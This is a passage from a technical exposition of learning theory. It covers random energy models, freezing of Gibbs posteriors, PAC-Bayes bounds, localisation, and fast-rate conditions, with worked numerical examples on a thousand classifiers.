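The same calculation for the binomial distribution gave β ≈ 314 and a bound of 0.154, compared with 294 and 0.153 for the normal distribution. The results differ because a binomial variable with mean 200 out of 1,000 is slightly less likely than a normal one to fall far below its mean.

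### Lucky samples

Beyond β_c, the annealed formula includes hypotheses that hardly any sample contains. At β = 588, it gets most of its value from empirical risks near R − βs²/n = 0.106. In the normal model, one of the thousand classifiers reaches a risk that low in about one sample in 20 billion. But exp(−588r) is so much larger there that these samples determine the average of Z, which is roughly 20,000 times its typical value. As β grows further, A_β drops below 0.153 and eventually below zero. The quenched free energy can't follow, since F_β ≥ r_min on every sample. (With true binomial errors A_β never becomes negative.)

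Gardner and Derrida (1989), in *The probability distribution of the partition function of the random energy model*, identified which samples determine the average of Z^ν for each power ν. After freezing (β > β_c), typical samples determine it if ν < β_c/β, and samples where Z is exponentially larger than usual determine it if ν is larger. The ordinary mean has ν = 1, so these atypical samples determine it after freezing. The average logarithm corresponds to the limit ν → 0, so it always reflects typical samples.

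Moments of Z can be misleading even before freezing. The average of Z² changes behaviour at β = β_c/√2, about 208 for the thousand classifiers, although the free energy has no transition there. Derrida found that each higher moment has its own critical temperature, and that expanding log Z around the mean of Z gives a divergent series at any temperature. He preferred to count the hypotheses at each energy level because the moments of that count all change behaviour at the same energy.

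Simulation can also hide the failure. A million simulated samples would almost certainly include none of the lucky ones, so averaging Z over them would give a value much closer to the quenched one. *Large-deviation analysis of rare resonances for the Many-Body localization transition* (2023) reports this effect for a related model, a polymer on a random tree. Running fewer simulations for the largest systems reduced the influence of the rare outliers that matter for the annealed free energy.

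### 0.153 or 0.16?

The leading-order formula gives a minimum of 0.153 for the thousand classifiers, but the expected minimum is about 0.16. The formula's value is too low because it includes only the exponential factor of the normal tail and omits the denominator. In the table of expected numbers, only 0.1 classifiers on average lie below 0.153. The expected number reaches one slightly above 0.16.

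Kistler finds the next correction by choosing the level at which the expected number of hypotheses stays of order one as the system grows. In the version that Levien and GrandPre give, with the constants included, the typical minimum lies b standard deviations below R, where

b = √(2 log M) − (log log M + log 4π)/(2√(2 log M)).

The mean of the minimum lies a further 0.577/√(2 log M) standard deviations below R. For M = 1,000, this puts the mean 3.72 − 0.60 + 0.16 = 3.27 standard deviations below R, at 0.159. The exact distance is 3.24 standard deviations.

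The correction disappears very slowly as M grows. For a million hypotheses, the leading term √(2 log M) is still about 8% too large. Derrida noticed that the free energy approaches its large-system limit very quickly above the critical temperature and very slowly below it. The minimum empirical risk is the zero-temperature case, so it converges slowly.

### One better hypothesis

If we add a classifier with a true risk of 0.18 to the thousand classifiers at 0.2, it becomes the best in the class, so R_inf is 0.18. Its empirical risk on a sample of 1,000 points is typically between 0.168 and 0.192, whereas the lowest empirical risk among the other thousand is about 0.159. The new classifier therefore has the lowest empirical risk in only about one sample in twenty. Otherwise, empirical risk minimisation returns a classifier whose true risk is two percentage points higher.

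To see when the better hypothesis wins, let its true risk be R − Δ. Its empirical risk differs from this by an amount of order s/√n, while the lowest of the others lies near R − s√(2 log M/n). For large M it therefore wins on most samples if

Δ > s√(2 log M/n), or equivalently n > 2s² log M/Δ².

With Δ = 0.02, the formula gives a required sample size of about 5,500. Replacing √(2 log M) = 3.72 with the exact value, 3.24, lowers this to 4,200, at which the better classifier wins roughly half the time. Winning on 95% of samples takes about 10,000 points. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of competitors, M, but with the inverse square of the advantage, Δ. Halving Δ therefore quadruples the required sample size, as does raising M to the fourth power.

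While Δ is below x_c, one of the ordinary hypotheses still has the lowest empirical risk, and the gap R_inf − E r_min is about x_c − Δ. In the example, the gap falls from 0.041 to 0.021 only because R_inf falls. Once Δ exceeds x_c, the hypothesis with the lowest true risk also has the lowest empirical risk on most samples, and the gap vanishes to leading order.

A higher temperature doesn't rescue the better hypothesis. Before freezing, its weight exp(−β(R − Δ)) exceeds the combined weight of the others if

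Δ > βs²/(2n) + (log M)/β.

The right side is smallest at β_c, where it equals x_c. So if Δ is below x_c, the Gibbs posterior does not concentrate on the better hypothesis at any temperature on a typical sample. If Δ is above x_c, the posterior concentrates on that hypothesis at a β below β_c, before the other hypotheses would have frozen. With 10,000 data points and Δ = 0.02, this happens near β = 414, while β_c is 929.

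The annealed bound is no longer tight in that case. At β = 414 it gives E r_min ≥ 0.176, while the actual value is 0.180. Most of the gap comes from the better hypothesis's sampling error, which lowers A_β even though no selection takes place. The rest comes from the thousand ordinary classifiers, which together contribute about a quarter as much to E Z as the better one does.

 

### When errors are correlated

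The main objection to the model is that real hypotheses do not err independently. Two neural networks with almost the same weights make almost the same mistakes. Physicists face the same problem with spin glasses. *The Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm applied to random optimization problems* (2012) explains that a standard spin glass has only about N² random couplings, which cannot produce 2^N unrelated energies. Derrida nevertheless used the independent model to estimate ground state energies for spin glasses on ordinary lattices, and reports that the estimates were within 10% of the true values.

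Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2019) make the same simplification in *Rethinking Generalisation*. They first compute the expected true risk of an empirical risk minimiser as if the hypotheses' losses were independent, then correct for chance correlations in the training set. For problems where some hypothesis fits the data perfectly, they find the uncorrected version broadly reasonable but too pessimistic. They describe ignoring correlations as equivalent to the annealed approximation. The two can differ, though, because the random energy model has independent risks and the annealed formula still fails beyond β_c.

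Grouping the hypotheses shows how correlation affects the minimum. Suppose there are K groups of M/K hypotheses, all with true risk R. Each hypothesis's sampling error has variance s²/n and is the sum of a part common to its group, which contributes a fraction a of the variance, and an individual part, which contributes the other 1 − a. Kistler solves the case K = √M, which is Derrida's generalised random energy model with two levels. The same counting argument works for other K.

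Let the group part lower the empirical risk by x₁ and the individual part by x₂. A typical sample contains such a hypothesis only if two conditions hold:

1. Some group reaches x₁, which requires nx₁²/(2as²) ≤ log K.
2. Some hypothesis reaches both values, which requires nx₁²/(2as²) + nx₂²/(2(1 − a)s²) ≤ log M.

The gap is the largest possible x₁ + x₂. Under the second condition alone, the best choice is x₁ = a x_c and x₂ = (1 − a)x_c, which gives the same gap x_c as for independent hypotheses. This choice also meets the first condition if a ≤ log K/log M. For larger a there are too few groups, and the gap falls to

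s√(2/n) × [√(a log K) + √((1 − a) log(M/K))].

The hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk is then the best member of the luckiest group. For smaller a, the hypotheses with the lowest empirical risk come from different groups, none of which is exceptional as a group, so these hypotheses behave as if they were independent.

For the thousand classifiers in ten groups of 100, the threshold is a = 1/3. The last column uses expected maxima for groups of this size instead of the leading-order formula.

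| Share of variance common to a group | Gap, leading order | Gap, approximate actual value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.041 |
| 1/3 | 0.047 | 0.039 |
| 0.9 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| 1 (ten distinct classifiers) | 0.027 | 0.019 |

A correlation of 0.9 within groups removes less than a third of the gap. The same correlation between every pair of classifiers would reduce the gap to 0.013. An error shared by only one group can still give a classifier in that group the lowest empirical risk, which an error shared by the whole class cannot do.

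The annealed free energy is the same in every row, so the lower bound on E r_min stays at 0.153 while the actual value rises from 0.159 to 0.18. With a = 0.9, the choice of group freezes at β ≈ 179, and the quenched free energy starts to differ from the annealed one there instead of at β ≈ 294. The choice within the group freezes only at β ≈ 759.

For normal risks with fixed means and variances, raising the correlations never lowers the expected minimum (Slepian's lemma). Independence therefore gives the largest gap among all classes whose correlations are zero or positive. For example, there are 1,001 distinguishable threshold classifiers on 1,000 points. With coin-flip labels, treating these classifiers as independent would predict a gap of 0.051, but the actual gap is 0.025 because neighbouring thresholds disagree on only one point.

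Few classes divide neatly into groups. Chaining, the general tool for correlated hypotheses, groups them at every scale. It measures the distance between two hypotheses by the standard deviation of the difference between their losses, and covers the class with balls of radius 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Each scale contributes its radius times √(log(number of balls)/n), and the sum is an upper bound on the gap, up to a constant factor. Copies of a hypothesis add nothing, because the same ball covers them all. If the risks are normal and the true risks equal, a refinement by Michel Talagrand also gives a lower bound of the same order. The annealed free energy cannot provide a positive lower bound of this kind, but the constants in Talagrand's bound are too loose to locate a minimum to within a percentage point.

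### Two uses in 2026

Correlation is less of an obstacle when the system's states are data points, since data points are often independent. In October 2026, Levien and GrandPre applied the model to softmax pooling. In this setting, each training example is a bag of many items, such as one patient's antibody sequences, and the label depends only on the highest-scoring item. Because a maximum is hard to train through, practitioners replace it with an average weighted by exp(λ × score) and adjust λ by gradient descent. The normalising constant of these weights is the partition function of a random energy model, with λ as the inverse temperature.

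Levien and GrandPre show that the weights freeze at λ = √(2α), where α is the logarithm of the bag size divided by the dimension of the data. Beyond that value, the pooled output no longer depends on λ to leading order, so training stops changing λ. Some bags also contain a planted item, which points in the direction to be learned and corresponds to the one better hypothesis. The planted item has the highest true score only if α is below half the square of its strength, which is the same kind of condition as n > 2s² log M/Δ². Even then, the training signal for the direction is negligible until the planted item's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others. In their simulations with normal data, runs that started on either side of this boundary split as predicted, although the theory becomes inaccurate close to it.

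*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) uses freezing to define memorisation in image generators. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise step by step. In the paper's simplified version, the model uses part of the noisy image, called a view here, to compute a posterior for each pixel over the training images the view could have come from. The energy of a training image is minus its log-likelihood given that view, up to a factor. For a view of a fresh image, these energies are independent because the training images are independent draws.

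The posterior freezes onto a few training images when the information that the view carries about the original image exceeds log D, where D is the number of training images. Otherwise it stays spread out, and the model generalises. Hunt and colleagues compared this prediction with posteriors computed on the CIFAR-10 and CelebA image datasets, where an upper bound on the information closely tracked or exceeded the measured values. Their proof allows for errors of order log log D/log D. This ratio is 0.22 for 50,000 images, so the change from generalising to memorising is gradual at realistic dataset sizes.

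## Bounding the true risk of the hypothesis that is chosen

The true risk of the chosen hypothesis can lie well above R_inf, so a learner who knows both minima still doesn't know how good that hypothesis is. To bound the true risk of whichever hypothesis the learner picks, Catoni uses the function Φ, the prior and the variational identity, which were also used to relate the minima.

### The basic inequality

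Fix β > 0 and let a = β/n.

1. For a single hypothesis θ, the calculation that introduced Φ gives
 E exp(β[Φ_a(R(θ)) − r(θ)]) ≤ 1.
2. Average over the prior and exchange the two averages. The expectation over samples of [prior average of exp(β[Φ_a(R) − r])] is then also at most 1.
3. The variational identity says that the logarithm of a prior average of exp(h) is the supremum over ρ of ρ(h) − KL(ρ, π). With h = β[Φ_a(R) − r], step 2 becomes
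 E exp(sup over ρ of {β[ρ(Φ_a(R)) − ρ(r)] − KL(ρ, π)}) ≤ 1.
4. Φ_a is convex, so ρ(Φ_a(R)) is at least Φ_a(ρ(R)). Hence
 E exp(sup over ρ of {β[Φ_a(ρ(R)) − ρ(r)] − KL(ρ, π)}) ≤ 1.

The inequality is useful because the supremum is inside the expectation. It therefore holds however the learner chooses ρ, even if the choice depends on the sample.

By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − ε, for all distributions ρ at once,

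Φ_a(ρ(R)) ≤ ρ(r) + [KL(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)]/β.

Apart from the constant log(1/ε)/β, the right side is the bracket that the Gibbs posterior minimises, and its minimum is F_β. Therefore

π_β(R) ≤ Φ⁻¹_{β/n}(F_β + log(1/ε)/β), where Φ⁻¹_a(q) = (1 − e^(−aq))/(1 − e^(−a)).

The free energy of the observed sample thus bounds the true risk of the Gibbs posterior. When a is small, Φ⁻¹_a(q) is about q + (a/2)q(1 − q). Raising β lowers F_β and log(1/ε)/β but increases the correction (a/2)q(1 − q).

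For the thousand independent classifiers with true risk 0.2, F_β at β = 300 is about 0.18 on a typical sample of 1,000 points. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.214.

### Drawing one hypothesis and keeping it

π_β(R) is the error rate of a mail provider that draws a new spam filter from the Gibbs posterior for every e-mail. Most providers would rather draw one filter and keep it. Catoni shows that the same bound covers them: with probability at least 1 − ε over the sample and the draw together,

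R(θ̂) ≤ Φ⁻¹_{β/n}(F_β + log(1/ε)/β).

To prove it, rewrite the prior average in step 2 as an average under ρ, which introduces the factor exp(−log(dρ/dπ)). Markov's inequality, applied jointly to the sample and the draw, gives

Φ_a(R(θ̂)) ≤ r(θ̂) + [log(dρ/dπ)(θ̂) + log(1/ε)]/β.

For the Gibbs posterior, log(dπ_β/dπ)(θ̂) is −βr(θ̂) − log Z. In the bound, the two terms in r(θ̂) cancel and leave F_β. The bound is therefore the same whichever filter is drawn, even if its empirical risk is unusually high.

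Alquier describes how Clerico and colleagues applied such single-draw bounds to gradient descent. Their prior is the distribution of the random initial weights and their posterior is the distribution of the trained weights. They explicitly bound the density ratio between the two, so they don't have to sample from the posterior.

### The winner among M hypotheses

Empirical risk minimisation corresponds to a ρ that puts all its mass on θ̂. With a uniform prior over M hypotheses, KL(ρ, π) is log M, and the inequality becomes

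R(θ̂) ≤ Φ⁻¹_{β/n}(r_min + log(M/ε)/β).

In the running example, r_min is about 0.16, M = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, so log(M/ε) is 9.9. The right side reaches its minimum of 0.216 near β = 368, and the true value is 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.230.

Taking expectations in the basic inequality instead of using Markov's inequality removes the term log(1/ε). The best bound on the expected true risk of the chosen classifier is then 0.206. Correcting for selection among a thousand classifiers raises the bound from 0.16 to 0.206, and requiring 95% confidence adds another 0.01.

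A single rule fixed in advance requires no correction for selection. Catoni's running illustration is a rule with an empirical risk of 0.2 on 1,000 points. At ε = 0.01, the upper bound on its true risk is smallest at β = 234, where it equals 0.2402. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.248.

A large class can make the bound worthless. Alquier considers the 2^1,000,100 networks with 10,000 inputs, 100 hidden units and weights that are each +1 or −1. If one labels 10,000 training images without error, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its true error rate by about 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, but his formula gives 5.9.) Keeping Φ and letting β go to infinity brings the bound just below 1, which is still uninformative.

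In a continuous class, a point mass on θ̂ has infinite relative entropy to the prior. Catoni replaces it with the prior restricted to the hypotheses that label the sample exactly as θ̂ does. The empirical risk stays at r_min, and the penalty log M becomes log(1/prior mass of that set). A class with Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension h can label some set of h points in every possible way, but no larger set. It produces at most (en/h)^h labellings of n points, so the penalty is at most h log(en/h) if the set's prior mass is at least one divided by the number of labellings.

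Threshold classifiers have h = 1, and for n = 1,000 this limit is 7.9. With uniformly distributed points and coin-flip labels, the actual penalty averages about 7.5 and r_min is about 0.475. At β = 290 and ε = 0.05 the bound is 0.55, while every threshold has a true risk of 0.5. The bound applies to a threshold drawn at random from the winning interval. Choosing a particular threshold in that interval instead changes the true risk by at most the interval's length, because two thresholds in the interval disagree on a new point with at most that probability.

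### Who may choose β

The bound holds for a β fixed before the sample arrives, yet the best β depends on the empirical risk. According to Catoni's approximation it is near

√(2n × penalty/(r(1 − r))),

where the penalty is the relative entropy plus log(1/ε) and r is the empirical risk.

For a single fixed rule, choosing β from the data requires no correction to the bound. The β that gives the strongest bound for a rule with true risk R(θ) depends on R(θ), which is unknown but not random. If the inequality holds at that β, it implies the bounds at all other β. The same reasoning covers a finite class if each hypothesis is given failure probability ε/M. The value 0.216 is therefore valid even though the minimum over β uses r_min.

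This argument does not apply to a general ρ. One remedy is to allow only a few values of β and divide ε among them. Alquier notes that the grid 1, 2, …, n adds log n to log(1/ε), whereas the powers of e up to n add only about log log n. For n = 1,000 there are seven such powers, which add log 7 ≈ 1.9.

Another remedy avoids β. Let kl(p, q) be the relative entropy between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. An inequality of Seeger's that Maurer sharpened, and which Alquier treats as central to the subject, says that with probability at least 1 − ε, for all ρ,

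kl(ρ(r), ρ(R)) ≤ [KL(ρ, π) + log(2√n/ε)]/n.

Minimising the finite-class bound over β gives the same inequality without the factor 2√n. For the thousand classifiers, that factor raises the bound from 0.216 to 0.228, but the bound that includes it holds for any posterior.

### How close the Gibbs posterior comes to the best hypothesis

A bound of 0.216 limits the true risk of the chosen hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether the class contains a much better one. We need a bound in terms of R_inf to determine that. Nobody can compute such a bound, but it shows how fast learning proceeds.

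Put ρ = π_β in the basic inequality and apply Jensen's inequality to the exponential and to Φ_a. The result is Φ_a(E π_β(R)) ≤ E F_β. Combining this with E F_β ≤ G_β gives

R_inf ≤ E π_β(R) ≤ Φ⁻¹_{β/n}(E F_β) ≤ Φ⁻¹_{β/n}(G_β).

As β grows, G_β tends to R_inf, and Φ⁻¹_{β/n}(q) exceeds q by at most β/(8n). So if β → ∞ and β/n → 0, the expected true risk of the Gibbs posterior tends to R_inf.

With M hypotheses and β = √(8n log M), the expected true risk is at most R_inf + √(log M/(2n)), as Alquier also derives. For M = n = 1,000, the second term is 0.059, the same value as in the bound on the gap between the minima. It is 0.059 even if the actual regret is zero.

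For a continuous class, let ν_γ be the population Gibbs distribution, whose density relative to the prior is proportional to exp(−γR). Then βG_β is the integral of the mean risk ν_γ(R) over γ from 0 to β. With Catoni's dimension D (without a margin), ν_γ(R) is at most R_inf + D/γ, and the resulting bound on G_β gives

E π_β(R) ≤ Φ⁻¹_{β/n}(R_inf + (D/β) log(eβ/D)) for β ≥ D.

### Localisation: starting the integral later

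The logarithm in this bound comes from the high-temperature part of the integral. The integral starts at γ = 0, where ν_γ is still the prior and most of its mass may lie on poor hypotheses. But the learner will never use the posterior at such temperatures, so it seems unnecessary to include that part of the curve in the bound.

Catoni's localisation removes it by using ν_γ itself as the prior. Nobody knows ν_γ, because it depends on R, but it does not depend on the sample, which is all that the basic inequality requires. Its relative entropy is

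KL(ρ, ν_γ) = KL(ρ, π) + γρ(R) − γG_γ.

Put this into the basic inequality with ρ = π_β, take expectations and use E F_β ≤ G_β again. With p = E π_β(R), the result is

βΦ_{β/n}(p) − γp ≤ βG_β − γG_γ = ∫_γ^β ν_ξ(R) dξ.

The integral now starts at γ. (γ must be below n(1 − e^(−β/n)), so that the left side increases with p.) In terms of the dimension, the right side is at most

(β − γ)R_inf + D log(β/γ).

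If γ is a fixed fraction of β, log(β/γ) is constant. In Alquier's comparison, the resulting excess over R_inf is of order √(D/n), whereas the earlier bound gives √(D log n/n).

Localisation helps, for example, when one classifier has true risk 0.2 and the other 999 have 0.5. The KL divergence of a point mass on the best classifier from the uniform prior is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, while its divergence from ν_40 is log(1 + 999e^(−12)) ≈ 0.006. If all thousand classifiers have the same true risk, ν_γ equals the prior and localisation does not reduce the divergence.

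The price is the term γp on the left side. For β = 2γ, Catoni simplifies the result to

E π_β(R) ≤ ν_{β/2}(R)/(1 − β/n) ≤ (R_inf + 2D/β)/(1 − β/n).

His example has D = 10, R_inf = 0.2 and n = 1,000. The best β is about 232, which gives a bound of 0.373. This is weak for a thousand data points because the simplification multiplies the whole risk, including R_inf, by 1/(1 − β/n), or 1.3 here, not because of localisation. The table compares this bound with the two that keep Φ.

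| Bound on the expected true risk (D = 10, R_inf = 0.2, n = 1,000) | β | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Localised, simplified | 232 | 0.373 |
| Not localised, Φ kept | 670 | 0.348 |
| Localised with γ = 100, Φ kept | 370 | 0.299 |

At this sample size the simplification loses more than localisation gains. With Φ kept, localisation cuts the excess over R_inf by a third.

These bounds contain R_inf, so a learner cannot evaluate them. An empirical version needs an upper bound on KL(ρ, ν_γ), and the free energies provide one on average. Subtracting the formula for KL(ρ, π_γ) from that for KL(ρ, ν_γ) and using E F_γ ≤ G_γ gives

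E KL(ρ, ν_γ) ≤ γ E[ρ(R) − ρ(r)] + E KL(ρ, π_γ).

For ρ = π_γ the last term vanishes. The left side is never negative, so on average the true risk of the Gibbs posterior is at least its empirical risk. Combining this with the basic inequality, Catoni finds for β < n/2 that

E π_β(r) ≤ E π_β(R) ≤ E π_β(r)/(1 − 2β/n).

The upper bound contains no relative entropy or dimension. For the thousand classifiers at β = 100, the mean empirical risk is about 0.184 and the upper bound is 0.23. The bound without localisation, Φ⁻¹_{β/n}(E F_β), is almost exactly 0.2 there, because the quenched and annealed free energies nearly agree at that temperature and all the true risks are equal.

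A version that holds with high probability needs a slightly different local prior and 2 log(1/ε) in place of log(1/ε). Catoni evaluates it for an empirical dimension of 10, r_min = 0.2, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. The Gibbs posterior at β = 693 then has a true risk of at most 0.332, or 0.372 using the linearised bound. Without localisation, the bound at the same β is 0.355.

Catoni advises practitioners to try the simplest bounds first, because the refined ones have looser constants and, with high-dimensional data, the sample is usually small relative to the model. The numbers support this advice. Localisation removes a logarithm, but at n = 1,000 this tightens the bound by only two to five percentage points, and a careless simplification cancels that gain.

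### Would a union bound do?

For empirical risk minimisation over a finite class, union bounds do as well as Catoni's methods, as some critics think. The union bound also gives 0.216, and it allows β to be chosen freely, which the PAC-Bayes argument does not.

A union bound can achieve the first half of localisation, so Catoni's reply that local bounds could hardly be obtained that way is too strong for that half. The bound can give each hypothesis θ a share of ε proportional to π(θ)exp(−γR(θ)), because these shares are unknown but not random. In a finite class, this is enough to replace log M with the localised penalty. Haussler and colleagues used the same information when they grouped hypotheses into shells of equal true risk. Alquier notes that Lecué and Mendelson reached a similar result for finite classes by a different technique.

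The second half is harder to reproduce with union bounds. To turn the localised bound into something a learner can compute, one must replace G_γ by F_γ, which requires controlling the logarithm of a prior average. Union bounds don't apply directly because this logarithm is not a list of failure events whose probabilities one could add. Catoni controls it by using the basic inequality at a negative temperature, where the roles of r and R are reversed. Union bounds might still work indirectly, but the free energy is the natural object here and more than a change of notation.

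### An exact formula for the gap between true and empirical risk

For the Gibbs posterior, the expected difference between true and empirical risk has an exact expression. Aminian and colleagues state it in terms of the information that the drawn hypothesis θ and the sample S carry about each other. Compare the joint distribution of θ and S with the distribution in which they are independent but have the same marginals. The relative entropy of the first to the second is the mutual information I. With the arguments swapped it is the lautum information L ("mutual" spelled backwards). Their sum is the symmetrised information, and

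E[π_β(R) − π_β(r)] = (I + L)/β.

The proof is short.

1. The marginal distribution of θ cancels from I + L. What remains is the average of log(dπ_β/dπ) under the joint distribution minus its average under the independent one.
2. This logarithm is −βr(θ) − log Z. Z depends only on the sample, whose distribution is the same in both cases, so it cancels too.
3. Under the joint distribution, the average of r(θ) is E π_β(r). Under the independent one, θ knows nothing of the sample, so r(θ) averages to R(θ), and the result is E π_β(R).

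The identity needs no independence between data points and no upper limit on the loss.

The identity also gives an upper bound on the gap g. For independent data and losses in [0,1], a standard information inequality gives g ≤ √(I/(2n)). Since the identity implies I ≤ βg, we get g² ≤ βg/(2n), and so g ≤ β/(2n). In the random energy model with s² = 0.16, the gap before freezing is about 0.16β/n, roughly a third of the bound. After freezing, the gap stays near 0.04 while the bound keeps growing with β. Aminian and colleagues point out that all bounds of order β/n fail in this way as the Gibbs posterior approaches empirical risk minimisation.

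Their second identity replaces the marginal distribution of θ by ν_β, the local prior at the posterior's own temperature:

E[π_β(R) − π_β(r)] = E[KL(π_β, ν_β) + KL(ν_β, π_β)]/β.

This form connects the gap to the two minima. The logarithm of dν_β/dπ_β is β(r − R + G_β − F_β). Averaged under ν_β and over samples, r and R cancel, since ν_β does not depend on the sample. Hence

E KL(ν_β, π_β)/β = G_β − E F_β.

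As β → ∞ with n fixed, the right side tends to R_inf − E r_min. In a finite class, the other divergence, E KL(π_β, ν_β)/β, must then tend to the regret, E R(θ̂) − R_inf, where θ̂ is drawn from the zero-temperature limit of the Gibbs posterior. So at zero temperature the two halves of the symmetrised divergence equal the two brackets in the identity of Berman and colleagues, which are the global winner's curse and the regret.

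With two coin-flip labels and the classifiers "always 1" and "always 0", the gap at β = 10 is 0.25. G_β − E F_β contributes 0.215 and the other divergence contributes 0.035. The second part shrinks like 1/β, as expected, because both classifiers have true risk 1/2, so neither has excess risk.

Aminian and colleagues also work out a continuous example, in which the learner estimates the mean of a d-dimensional vector from n independent observations under squared loss. Each coordinate has variance σ², and the prior on the mean is Gaussian with variance σ₀² per coordinate. The gap is

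(2dσ²/n) × σ₀²/(σ₀² + 1/(2β)).

As β → ∞, the gap rises to 2dσ²/n. The minimiser θ̂ is then the sample mean, for which E r_min = dσ²(1 − 1/n) and E R(θ̂) = dσ²(1 + 1/n), while R_inf = dσ². Half of the limiting gap is the difference between R_inf and E r_min, and the other half is the regret, E R(θ̂) − R_inf.

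## Comparing each hypothesis with the best one: gaps of order 1/n

When a learner estimates a mean under squared loss, the gap between R_inf and E r_min is dσ²/n. The general bounds on this gap shrink only as 1/√n because they allow for the full sampling error of every empirical risk, including the part that all hypotheses share. Subtracting the best hypothesis's empirical risk from each empirical risk removes that shared part.

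### The relative free energy

Let θ* attain R_inf, and replace r(θ) by r(θ) − r(θ*). The relative free energy is

F′_β = −(1/β) log [prior average of exp(−β(r(θ) − r(θ*)))].

On a given sample r(θ*) is a constant, so F′_β is simply F_β − r(θ*), and the Gibbs posterior stays the same. The expectation of F′_β is E F_β − R_inf, which tells us nothing new about the quenched free energy. The annealed version does change, because r(θ*) varies from sample to sample together with r(θ):

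A′_β = −(1/β) log E [prior average of exp(−β(r(θ) − r(θ*)))].

For M hypotheses with a uniform prior, the low-temperature inequality and Jensen's inequality now give

R_inf − E r_min ≤ (log M)/β − A′_β = (1/β) log [sum over θ of E exp(−β(r(θ) − r(θ*)))].

If the class consists of a thousand copies of one classifier, every term of the sum is 1, so the bound is (log 1,000)/β. Unlike the ordinary annealed bound, it goes to the correct gap of zero as β grows.

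The improvement is also large for one classifier θ* with true risk 0.2 and 999 independent ones with true risk 0.5. On a single data point, each poor classifier does worse than θ* with probability 0.4 and better with probability 0.1. At β = n log 2 ≈ 693, each data point contributes a factor of 0.4 × ½ + 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 = 0.9. The 999 poor classifiers therefore add 999 × 0.9^1,000 to the sum, and the gap is below 10⁻⁴⁵. The ordinary annealed bound was 0.004, and nearly all of that was an allowance for the sampling error of θ*.

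### The central condition

Suppose that for some c > 0

E exp(−c(loss of θ − loss of θ*)) ≤ 1 for every θ,

where the expectation is over one new data point. Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, call this the central condition. It leads to a gap of order 1/n in four steps.

1. Set β = cn. For independent data, E exp(−β(r(θ) − r(θ*))) is the n-th power of the expectation in the condition, so it is at most 1.
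2. Averaging over the prior keeps it at most 1. Hence A′_β ≥ 0.
3. By Jensen's inequality E F′_β ≥ A′_β, so E F_β ≥ R_inf.
4. For M hypotheses, F_β ≤ r_min + (log M)/β. Taking expectations and putting in β = cn gives

R_inf − E r_min ≤ (log M)/(cn).

For a continuous class, the right side becomes η + D/(cn), where D again measures how little prior mass lies within η of the minimum on a typical sample. The losses need not be bounded. Step 3 also shows that the quenched free energy lies between R_inf and G_β for a β proportional to n, whereas the earlier argument needed β/n to go to zero.

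For log loss with a correct model, c = 1. The exponential of minus the loss difference is then the likelihood ratio p(y|x, θ)/p(y|x, θ*). If y has distribution p(y|x, θ*), the expected ratio is the sum of p(y|x, θ) over all y, which is 1. With M = n = 1,000, the gap is at most 6.9/1,000 ≈ 0.007. The mean-estimation example is also a case of log loss, because dividing the squared loss by 2σ² turns it into a Gaussian log loss, up to a constant. The gap then becomes d/(2n).

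A wrong model can satisfy the condition too. Van Erven and colleagues recover Li's (1999) result that c = 1 still works for log loss if the set of densities is convex. For the squared loss (y − f)²/2, with outcomes and predictions between −B and B, a convex class that contains its own best predictor satisfies the condition with c = 1/(4B²).

The bound holds on average over samples. On a single sample, R_inf − r_min is the sum of R_inf − r(θ*) and r(θ*) − r_min. The first term is typically of order 1/√n and can have either sign. The second is small on nearly every sample, since by Markov's inequality it is at most log(M/δ)/(cn) with probability at least 1 − δ.

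### Which classification problems satisfy it

For 0–1 loss we can solve for c. Let p₊ be the probability that θ errs on a new point and θ* does not, and p₋ the probability of the reverse. The condition becomes

p₋(e^c − 1) ≤ p₊(1 − e^(−c)), which simplifies to c ≤ log(p₊/p₋).

The best c for a class is the smallest value of log(p₊/p₋) among its members.

Suppose each label is flipped at random with probability 0.1, and θ* always predicts the unflipped label. Wherever another binary classifier disagrees with θ*, θ* is right nine times out of ten. So c = log 9 ≈ 2.2, whatever other classifiers the class contains. For the four spam filters and their 100 e-mails, cn would be about 220, the inverse temperature a Bayesian would use if they expected 10% of the labels to be wrong.

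The threshold classifiers give an example, with 1,000 uniformly distributed points, a true threshold of 1/2 and 10% of labels flipped. As the threshold moves away from 1/2, each point it passes adds an error with probability 0.9 and removes one with probability 0.1. A random-walk calculation shows that the threshold with the fewest errors on the sample makes on average 0.24 fewer errors than the threshold 1/2. The gap is 0.00024, and it falls like 1/n. With coin-flip labels, the same class had a gap of 0.025, about a hundred times larger. The bound D/(cn) is about 0.003, which is too high by a factor of more than ten. Part of the excess comes from D, which grows like log n although the number of errors saved does not.

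The thousand independent classifiers with true risk 0.2 fail the condition, because p₊ and p₋ are both 0.16 for any two of them, so no positive c works. If the condition held, the gap would be of order 1/n, but their actual gap of 0.041 shrinks like 1/√n. Van Erven and colleagues prove more generally that, for bounded losses, no positive c works if some hypotheses have true risks equal to R_inf or arbitrarily close to it, while the variance of the difference between their losses and those of θ* stays above a fixed positive number.

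If one classifier is slightly better than the rest, the condition holds again, but the 1/n bound can still be larger than the general bound √(log M/(2n)). With one classifier at risk 0.19 and 999 independent ones at risk 0.2, c is 0.064. For n = 1,000, the 1/n bound is then 0.108 and the general bound is 0.059. The 1/n bound is smaller only above about 3,400 data points.

When the condition holds, the regret of empirical risk minimisation is also of order 1/n. For losses in [0,1], van Erven and colleagues show that R(θ̂) exceeds R_inf by at most 5 max(1, 1/c) log(M/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For M = n = 1,000, c ≥ 1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.05. The converse is false, because the thousand equally good classifiers violate the condition even though choosing any of them gives zero regret.

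### Margins, and rates between 1/n and 1/√n

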